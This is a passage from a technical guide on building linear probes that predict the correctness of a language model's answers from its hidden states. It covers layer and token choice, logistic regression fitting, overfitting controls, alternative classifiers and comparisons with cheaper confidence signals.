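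The layer and token should be chosen without the test set, because the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. Afzal and colleagues plotted test accuracy for 33 layers, counting the input to the first layer as one, and appear to have chosen the best layer from these results. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If these errors were independent across layers, the best of 33 equally good layers would score about three points above its true accuracy on average. The real bias is smaller, because neighbouring layers make similar mistakes.

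Di Cicco avoided the problem with nested cross-validation. For each of 50 random splits, the procedure set aside 20% of the tasks for testing and divided the rest into five parts. To choose the layer, it trained on four parts and scored on the fifth, in rotation. Then it refitted the probe on all the training tasks and scored it once on the test tasks. The chosen layer varied from split to split, as one would expect when the layers are about equally good. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and the last layer in two.

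### What each token position can contain

The choice of token matters more than the choice of layer in one respect. A hidden state cannot reflect text that comes after its token, so the choice of token sets a hard limit on what the probe can detect.

| Hidden state read at | Can reflect | Cannot reflect |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | The question, and how likely the model is to answer it correctly | Which answer the model goes on to sample |
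| A point during the reasoning | The question and the steps so far | Later steps, including corrections |
| Last token of the exact answer | The question, any reasoning, and the answer itself | Anything the model adds afterwards |
| Last token of the response | The whole response | Nothing is out of reach, but information about the answer may have faded |
| Average over the response | The whole response | The order of the tokens, except as far as each hidden state already reflects it |

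The last token is often a full stop or an end-of-text marker, where the model has little left to predict, and the answer may be many tokens earlier. In a long response, the hidden state at the last token may also reflect how the response ended more than the answer it contains.

Averaging has a simple effect on a linear probe. Because the probe only multiplies and adds, applying it to the average hidden state gives the same total as applying it to every token and averaging the totals:

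w · average(h) + b = average(w · h + b)

If a response has 60 tokens and the answer takes up two of them, those two contribute a thirtieth of the average hidden state. Averaging therefore suits a signal spread over the response better than one concentrated in the answer.

### The exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the signal is concentrated. They used four models current in 2024, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and ten datasets covering facts, common sense, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. The models wrote free-form answers, always choosing the most probable token. The probe was a logistic regression on the output of a layer's feed-forward block, which had worked about as well as the hidden state in early trials.

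The exact answer tokens are those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes later. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". When the exact answer spans several tokens, reading the last one worked better than reading the first, probably because the model hasn't processed the whole answer until then.

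The table gives the probes' AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models. In Winobias, the model must identify which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences that either follow or contradict gender stereotypes.

| Token read | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: TriviaQA | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
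| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token is best in every column, but its gain over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. Results for base Mistral, which has no instruction tuning, cover all ten datasets and are more mixed. On three sets of factual questions answered from memory, the exact answer token scored between 0.01 lower and 0.02 higher than the last token. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the end of the question was best, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.84 for the exact answer token.

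Part of the gain on open-ended questions could come from how Orgad and colleagues located the answer. They first searched the response for the reference answer. If the search failed, they prompted an instruction-tuned Mistral to copy out the short answer, and they dropped the question after five failed attempts. A response that contains the reference answer is usually right, so the search located most of the right answers and Mistral located most of the wrong ones. If Mistral tended to copy an extra word, for example, the probe could learn to recognise that kind of token instead of an error.

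A deployed system has no reference answer to search for. Orgad and colleagues also had each model extract the exact answers from 1,000 of its own TriviaQA responses, which worked 95% to 99% of the time. This shows that the method is practical, but the success rate does not measure the AUROC of a probe that reads the extracted positions. Anyone building a probe should extract right and wrong answers by the same method, without using the reference.

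Another experiment is better evidence that these probes detect something about the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. A probe that detected only the difficulty of the question would have scored all 30 answers about the same, so it could not have helped pick the right one.

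They also trained probes to recognise different kinds of error on TriviaQA. The probes were good at spotting questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at spotting questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. This suggests that uncertainty is easier to detect from hidden states than consistent error.

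Orgad and colleagues also trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Their score was the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards would still count as having found a signal. Most probes scored above 0.5 on the other datasets, but this score can never fall below 0.5, so a value slightly above it is very weak evidence of transfer. The probes also rarely did better on a new dataset than the lowest token score within the exact answer, a measure of output confidence that needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

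Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than one universal signal. Their results fit that view, but probes trained on one narrow dataset can also fail to transfer because they learned that dataset's confounds.

### Reading before the answer

Reading the hidden state before generation gives an earlier estimate, but without any information about the particular answer. Di Cicco's probe had an AUROC of 0.881, among the stronger results of this kind, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. To check how much of this came from length, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the prompt's token count, then subtracted the predictions. A probe trained on what remained still had an AUROC of 0.842. More flexible models that used only prompt length had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.657, no better than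 the simple length baseline.

Length is only one sign of a hard task, though. The 444 programming tasks were divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, but Di Cicco did not compare the probe with the tier labels or score it within a tier. A probe that detected hard problems from their content would still pass the length test. The limit of 1,024 tokens per solution may also have truncated some solutions, probably on the harder tasks.

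Afzal and colleagues ran a stronger check on the same issue. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to solve problems from three mathematics datasets step by step, and balanced the data so half of the solutions were right. Their classifier was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone.

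With hidden states from the end of the question, the probe was right 60% to 76% of the time and beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Its best result was 76.4% on olympiad problems for Llama, where BERT scored 69.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the wording of the question accounts for most of what the probe could predict there.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, report a contrary result. They used linear probes on layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last prompt token, for eight multiple-choice datasets. The probes could often predict which option the model would choose after writing an explanation, with 88% accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions. But when Ashok and May tried to predict whether the choice would be wrong, accuracy was "consistently poor and near random". They suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if recognising it takes knowledge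 the model lacks.

That explanation is incomplete, because a model that lacks the knowledge to correct an answer may still have a hidden state that reflects its uncertainty. Lucky guesses are not enough to explain the result either. If a model knew half the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, a probe that perfectly detected which answers it knew would still have an AUROC of 0.9.

Two other explanations seem more likely. Programming tasks and olympiad problems vary widely in visible difficulty, while exam questions of one type may vary less. Ashok and May also describe accuracy rather than AUROC, and they give no figures for this test. If a model is right on most questions, a probe can rank its answers fairly well and still be no more accurate than always predicting "right". The result is a good reason to test multiple-choice questions separately, but it is reported in too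 little detail to show that pre-generation readings fail on them.

For multiple-choice questions, the hidden state should at least be read at a token after the options. Kavuri and colleagues tried to predict the letter of the correct option before the model had seen any options, and their accuracy was 26% to 29%, against 25% for guessing. Earlier tokens are generally a poor choice. In one of Ashok and May's datasets, probes on the first quarter of the question were close to random at predicting the model's choice, and accuracy jumped at the last few tokens.

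### Reading during the reasoning

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives a probe many more tokens to read. A model may reach several intermediate answers before the final one, so a researcher has to decide which answer the correctness label refers to.

Afzal and colleagues labelled every point in the reasoning with the correctness of the final answer. They read the hidden state after the model had written 10% of its response, 20%, and so on. More text often helped surprisingly little:

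| Model and dataset | Before writing | After half | After all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad problems | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA (algebra) | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad problems | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

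On Llama's olympiad problems, the probe did no better reading the entire solution than reading the question, so it was probably detecting difficulty throughout. The large jump for Mistral on AQuA occurred because Mistral often wrote that the question or the options might contain a mistake when its result matched none of the options. BERT's accuracy on that dataset also rose, to 71.8%. Afzal and colleagues also limited responses to 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged about 400, so some solutions may again have been labeled wrong because they were cut off.

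A probe may predict success before the model has found the answer. When Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama and asked for an immediate answer, it often differed from the one Llama gave when allowed to finish. On olympiad problems, the two answers agreed only 57% of the time, even when Llama had already generated 99% of its text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, gave each intermediate answer its own label. They used six models trained to reason at length, three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and the harder AIME) and a logic dataset called KnowLogic. They prepared the data in four steps:

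1. Split the reasoning into paragraphs, and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the intermediate answer in each chunk, if there is one, and compare it with the correct answer.
3. Merge chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.
4. Store the final-layer embedding at the last token of each chunk.

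The probe could be linear or have a small hidden layer of 16 or 32 units. Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest of the ten probes most accurate on validation data, which was linear for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The last layer was good enough here, but it may not be the best, since they did not try others. The probe may work well at this position because the model is about to either accept the answer or start checking it, and correctness is relevant to that choice.

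Calibration was also good, though not as good as Zhang and colleagues say. They summarize the ECE as below 0.1, but their table has values from 0.01 to 0.14, with three above 0.1 and three equal to it. Four of those six are for AIME, where the test set had at most 30 problems.

These AUROCs pool chunks from many problems. The intermediate answers may be nearly all right for an easy problem and nearly all wrong for a hard one, so a probe could score well by detecting easy problems. A researcher would have to compare chunks from the same problem to show that the probe distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within the same reasoning.

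Zhang and colleagues also read hidden states partway through a chunk, before the intermediate answer appeared. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. The two lower figures mean little by themselves, because always predicting "right" would score about 77%, the share of intermediate answers in the training data that were right. AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk, which is better evidence that hidden states predict correctness better closer to the answer.

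The most practical result is on stopping early. Zhang and colleagues applied the probe to each intermediate answer of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, and accepted the first one whose estimate passed a threshold:

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | none |
| Stop at 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The loss of 0.4 points at the lower threshold amounts to about two of the roughly 500 test problems. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers scored about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.8, while using a similar number of tokens. But a fixed number is a weak baseline. A rule that stopped when two intermediate answers in a row agreed might save as many tokens without access to hidden states.

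A threshold like this depends on calibration, which worsened more than ranking did when Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The table shows AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with ECE in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
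| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH worked almost as well on the other. On AIME, the probe trained on KnowLogic ranked intermediate answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right in the MATH training data and only 35% in AIME's, so a probe trained on MATH would tend to be overconfident on AIME. A threshold of 0.85 chosen on MATH could therefore stop the model at many wrong answers on harder problems.

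## Fitting the logistic regression

A researcher who has a hidden state and a correctness label for each answer fits the probe by finding the weights w and bias b whose probabilities best match the labels. A computer can do this in seconds. But a hidden state often contains more numbers than there are labelled answers, so a probe can match every training label without learning anything about correctness.

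### The loss and its gradient

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the probe's probabilities fit the labels. For an answer with label y and estimated probability p, it is

loss = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is −ln(p) for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. If the probe gives a right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If ten answers share the same hidden state and seven are right, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.7. Minimising the loss therefore favours accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

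Most researchers add an L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights:

objective = average loss + (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Here d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting makes a weight large only if that reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. The penalty usually leaves out the bias b.

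To reduce the objective, the researcher needs its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. Let z = w·h + b be the probe's score before the sigmoid. The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Multiplying them leaves p − y. Since each weight multiplies one number in h, the gradient for a single answer is

gradient for w = (p − y)h

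gradient for b = p − y

The researcher averages these gradients over all training answers and adds λw to the gradient for w. Gradient descent then repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from w and b until w and b stop changing. With the penalty, the objective has only one minimum, so the starting values don't affect the result. At that minimum the gradient for b is zero, so the average predicted probability equals the share of right answers in the training data.

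### One update by hand

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.4), and the current probe has w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0.2. The score is

z = 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2

and p = sigmoid(1.2) = 0.77. If the answer was wrong, then y = 0 and p − y = 0.77. The gradient is 0.77 × (1.5, 0.4) = (1.15, 0.31) for the weights and 0.77 for the bias. Ignoring the penalty, a step of size 0.5 gives

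w = (0.8 − 0.58, −0.5 − 0.15) = (0.22, −0.65)

b = 0.2 − 0.38 = −0.18

The new score is about −0.11, so p falls from 0.77 to 0.47, and the loss on this answer falls from 1.46 to 0.64. The update is larger when p is further from the label. If the answer had been right, p − y would have been only −0.23, and the update would have raised p from 0.77 to 0.83.

A step changes the score by the step size times (y − p) times one plus the sum of the squared entries of h. In this example the last factor is 3.41. If h had 2,560 entries with a typical size of 1, that factor would be about 2,561, and a step size of 0.5 would lower the score by nearly a thousand after one wrong answer. Fitting software therefore takes much smaller steps or adjusts their size automatically.

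### From stored hidden states to a finished probe

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Standardise each number in the hidden state, using only the training data.
2. Choose the penalty by cross-validation, keeping all answers to a question in the same fold.
3. Fit w and b on the whole training set with that penalty.
4. Score the probe once on held-out questions.

To standardise a number in the hidden state, the researcher subtracts its training mean and divides by its training standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty would depend on each number's scale. If one number is typically 100 times larger than another, it needs a weight only a hundredth as large to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times smaller. The researcher must standardise the test data with the same means and standard deviations.

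A finished probe can also be converted to work directly on unstandardised hidden states by dividing each weight w_j by the standard deviation s_j of its number and changing the bias to b − Σ w_j m_j / s_j, where m_j is the training mean. The converted weights are a poor guide to which numbers matter because, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*, dividing by the standard deviation gives large weights to numbers that barely vary.

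A sensible search for the penalty strength λ covers several powers of ten. Software often uses a setting called C instead of λ. In the widely used Python tool scikit-learn, the page *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* defines C as the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With n training answers, C = 1/(λn). For 1,000 answers, the default of C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.001, and C = 0.001 corresponds to λ = 1. Keeping C fixed while adding data therefore weakens the penalty relative to the average loss.

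The default regularization can be far too weak for hidden states. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that lowering C from 1 to 0.001 raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 across three instruction-tuned models and three datasets. Researchers who tune a new kind of probe but leave the logistic regression at the default could mistake a gain that large for a benefit of the new probe.

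The folds are the parts of the training data that cross-validation holds out in turn, as in Di Cicco's study. Grouping the folds by question matters most when each question has many rows. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses about 1.77 million hidden states per layer for one model, from only 9,120 questions. A random split would put neighbouring tokens from the same chain of reasoning in both the training and the test data, so the study splits its folds by question.

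The measure used to choose the penalty should depend on how the probe will be used. A strong penalty shrinks the weights and moves every predicted probability towards the average, which can make the probe underconfident without changing how it ranks answers. If the probabilities themselves matter, the penalty with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out folds is a better choice than the one with the highest AUROC.

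### Why perfect training accuracy means nothing

If each hidden state has d numbers, a linear probe can perfectly separate up to d + 1 examples however they are labelled, provided they are in general position, meaning that they don't line up in some special way. In two dimensions, for instance, a straight line can separate any labelling of three points unless all three lie on one line. But it can't always separate four points, such as the corners of a square when one diagonal pair has one label and the other pair has the other.

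The general result follows from counting unknowns. Suppose we want a score of exactly +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one. Each example gives one equation, w·h + b = ±1, in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the bias). With d + 1 examples in general position, the number of equations equals the number of unknowns, and a solution exists whatever the labels are. With fewer examples, there are infinitely many solutions.

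For Qwen3-4B, the logistic regression has d + 1 = 2,561 parameters. Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks and trained on about 355 of them at a time. With a weak enough penalty, the regression could have fitted those 355 results perfectly, even if they had been random coin flips, so only the score on held-out tasks can show whether the hidden states predict correctness.

Having slightly more than d + 1 examples doesn't solve the problem. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes a result by Thomas Cover for random labels that are half right and half wrong. When d is large, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate the examples if there are fewer than 2d of them, and almost certainly can't if there are more. For Qwen3-4B, this limit is 5,120 examples. Uneven labels raise the limit to about 3.9d, or about 10,000 examples, when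 90% of the random labels are the same, according to Candès and Sur's formula, which assumes normally distributed inputs. The limit is higher still when the labels depend on the hidden state.

Without a penalty, the fit also fails to converge when the data are separable. If the probe gives every right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of −1, the average loss is 0.31. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves every example on the same side of the boundary but cuts the loss to 0.00005, and multiplying by ten again cuts it further. The weights grow without limit, and the probabilities all approach 0 or 1. An L2 penalty stops this growth, which is why a probe with more dimensions than examples needs one.

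### A control with random labels

A probe can score well on new data partly by memorising its training data, if the new data repeat something from training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. There is no reason for the activations to contain these random labels, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label.

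A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have done nearly as well on labels with no linguistic meaning. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units cut its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and barely lowered its accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, didn't reliably help.

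Accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the probes used a model with random weights, so high accuracy on random labels can mean that the activations make words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang saw a related effect in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but a smaller gap between real and random labels (26.0 points against 31.4).

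For a correctness probe, the closest equivalent is to give each question a random label that all its sampled answers share. If the researcher has split the data by question, a probe trained on these labels should have a test AUROC of about 0.5. A clearly higher score means that some questions, or close copies of them, appear in both the training and test sets. Shuffling the labels answer by answer is a much weaker test, because the training labels are then unrelated to the test labels and even a network that had memorised its whole training set would score about 0.5. Lee and colleagues report 0.500 for their random-label control but don't say how they assigned the labels. Their result is some evidence against coding errors, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise.

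### Three alternatives

Logistic regression is one of several ways to turn hidden states into a correctness score. In the formulas below, μ₁ is the average hidden state for right answers and μ₀ is the average for wrong ones.

| Classifier | Formula | What the researcher has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | score = (μ₁ − μ₀)·h | Two averages |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | score = (Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀))·h + b | Two averages and the covariance matrix Σ |
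| Logistic regression | p = sigmoid(w·h + b) | w and b, by minimising the loss |
| Small neural network | p = sigmoid(v·relu(Wh + a) + c) | W, a, v and c, by minimising the loss |

The difference of means needs no optimisation, but it doesn't account for how much each number varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. LDA corrects for this with the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among answers with the same label and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a hidden state has two unrelated, normally distributed numbers with variances of 1 and 9, and both are on average 1 higher for right answers. The difference of means gives both a weight of 1 and has an AUROC of 0.67. LDA gives them weights of 1 and 1/9 and has an AUROC of 0.77.

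The drawback of LDA is that it requires estimating many quantities. For a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 3.3 million separate entries, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors in their estimates. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing LDA's training data from 20,000 examples to 1.2 million still raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 for two models. A common remedy for small datasets is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with a mixture such as (1 − α)Σ + αI. The identity matrix, I, represents numbers that are uncorrelated and equally variable.

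Logistic regression lies between the difference of means and LDA, and the penalty determines where. With a very strong penalty, w stays close to zero and every answer gets roughly the same probability π, the share of right answers in the training data. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

w ≈ π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)/λ

which points along the difference of means. With a weak penalty and plenty of data, w can use the correlations between numbers as LDA does. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that the two directions coincide given unlimited data, provided that right and wrong answers have the same covariance.

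The direction that classifies best may not be the best one for changing a model's behaviour. *The Geometry of Truth* tests this by moving LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for false statements along a direction learned from other statements. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. With LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. These results are not a reason to avoid logistic regression for a correctness probe, because the probe only has to classify and the experiments concern the truth of supplied statements.

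A small neural network can draw curved boundaries because its relu function replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets different hidden units respond in different regions of the space. With 32 hidden units and 2,560 inputs, the network has 81,985 parameters, compared with 2,561 for logistic regression, and its result depends on the random starting values. Srey and colleagues found that networks helped with weaker inputs, such as a single confidence score, but added little when the input was a hidden state, and that larger probes generally transferred worse to other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues, however, found that small networks beat every linear probe on their main task. Logistic regression is still the right place to start, because a network's extra accuracy is only meaningful when compared with a well-tuned linear probe.

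### How much the difference of means explains

Lee and colleagues measured how much of a probe's performance comes from the difference of means alone. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets: 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval, and 5,848 from FaithDial, a set of conversations in which replies should stick to supplied facts. The datasets supplied paired right and wrong answers, which the models only read. The probes used the hidden state at the last token, and the single-layer results come from the best layer for each model and dataset. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

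| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Difference of means plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Average of logistic regressions on five layers | 0.954 |
| All directions except the difference of means | 0.499 |

The full regularised regression is a better choice for a probe than the difference of means. The difference of means ranks 16.6% of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, and the regression only 4.8%, so the other directions remove about 70% of the ranking errors. This counts against Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a single shift in the mean dominates the signal, although the difference of means does achieve 74% of the regression's gain over chance.

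Removing the difference of means gives right and wrong answers the same average hidden state. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The score would therefore be about 0.5 however many directions had helped the original probe, so the fall to 0.499 does not show that the signal is one-dimensional.

The two-number example shows how the other directions can help even though they are useless alone. The difference of means there is (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves only the first number minus the second. This difference has the same average for right and wrong answers and can't predict correctness by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the sum of the two numbers. LDA uses it to cancel some of that noise, raising the result from 0.67 to 0.77.

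Deleting the direction that a fitted probe uses can leave the same information available to a new probe. Jiang deleted this direction in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the first probe uses only the first copy, deleting its direction leaves the second intact. Deleting the difference of means, (1, 1), would remove both.

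Lee and colleagues also tested whether the boundary needs to be curved. A network with 256 hidden units had an AUROC within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations. It is less clear how much the penalty contributed, because the paper gives two figures for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.928 in one table and 0.950 in another.

Lee and colleagues scored a logistic regression at every layer by cross-validation within the training data, kept the five best layers, and averaged their probabilities. The average scored only 0.002 higher than the best single layer, but the method is still useful because they picked that single layer with hindsight, which averaging doesn't require. The middle layer scored 0.941 and the last layer 0.918, so choosing good layers mattered more than averaging them.

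The main limitation of the study is that the models did not write the answers. Lee and colleagues ran a small test on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to TruthfulQA questions, and 447 of the answers were correct. The difference of means from the paired data ranked these answers with an AUROC of 0.477, indistinguishable from guessing, and was nearly perpendicular to the difference of means for the model's own answers. The 0.952 is therefore no guide to how well a correctness probe will work. The test doesn't show that a probe trained on the model's own answers would fail, because Lee and colleagues don't report training one.

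The cross-validation may have raised the scores too. The paper describes folds balanced by label but doesn't mention grouping by question. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 4,135 examples include about five answers per question, and several of those can be rewordings of the same right answer. A probe could then be tested on a rewording of an answer it was trained on.

The directions also differed between datasets. Their average similarity was 0.12 between datasets and 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different topics, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that different kinds of error have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a writing style, so a probe that detected the style of the wrong answers would show the same pattern.

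### How many labels to collect

With a good penalty, a probe can work with far fewer labelled answers than the thousands that the separability limits might suggest. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that its estimate of the correctness direction from class means stopped improving at about 50 labelled examples. Logistic regression on the same examples had an accuracy within 2.1 percentage points of that estimate's. The comparison shows that 50 labels can produce a usable probe, though logistic regression might still improve with more.

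In other studies, returns diminished at larger training sets. Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labels, but each of their datasets had at most about 1,000 training examples, so they could not test much larger sets. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a logistic regression trained on 1,000 factual questions performed very similarly to one trained on 2,000. Lee and colleagues found that a method restricted to three directions beat the full logistic regression with 200 labels or fewer, but the full regression did better with 500 or more.

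About 1,000 training questions is therefore a reasonable first target for a single kind of question. The researcher can check whether that is enough by fitting the probe on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 questions and scoring each version on the same held-out set. If the AUROC is still rising between 500 and 1,000, more labels are likely to help.

The test set also needs labels, and it can easily be too small. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05, which is larger than most of the differences between classifiers in this section. With 500 of each, the margin is about ±0.02.

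## Scoring the probe against cheaper signals

Several signals predict correctness without labelled answers or access to hidden states, so a probe is worth building only if it outperforms them.

### The cheaper signals

| Signal | How to compute it | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Count the tokens | None |
| Log-probability | Add or average the logarithms of the answer tokens' probabilities | None |
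| First-token confidence | Measure how concentrated the probabilities are at the answer's first token | None |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true, and read the probability of "True" | One more prompt |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 | One more short reply |
| Agreement between samples | Generate about ten more answers and count how many match | Ten more answers, plus the comparisons |

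Researchers compute log-probability scores in several ways. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. This product falls as answers get longer, so many researchers average the logarithms instead, which here corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. Others take the lowest token probability, 0.5. All three scores also depend on wording. For example, a model can put nearly all its probability on answers that name Canberra as the capital, but split it between those that begin with "Canberra" and those that begin with "The".

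Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a signal that uses only the first meaningful token of the answer. They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln(100), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

The result is 1 if one token has all the probability, 0.5 if ten share it equally, and 0 if all 100 share it equally. Gabriel and Wang compared this score with other signals on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The table gives average AUROCs for three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

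| Signal | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning with ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in exact wording with ten samples | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence did at least as well as agreement in meaning while requiring about an eleventh as much generation, although its lead was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. Answer length doesn't explain the result, since it correlated weakly with first-token confidence (between −0.11 and −0.25), and even more weakly after Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness.

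The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83. First-token confidence, which requires no training, had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.79 on the same dataset. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the models and graders differed, but an AUROC of about 0.8 on trivia questions doesn't show that a probe is needed. First-token confidence is less promising for long answers, where the first token may have little to do with the final result.

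### What hidden states add to the other signals combined

A system can use all the lower-compute signals at once, so outperforming each one separately is not enough. A probe that outperforms the best of them may still only repeat information they already contain.

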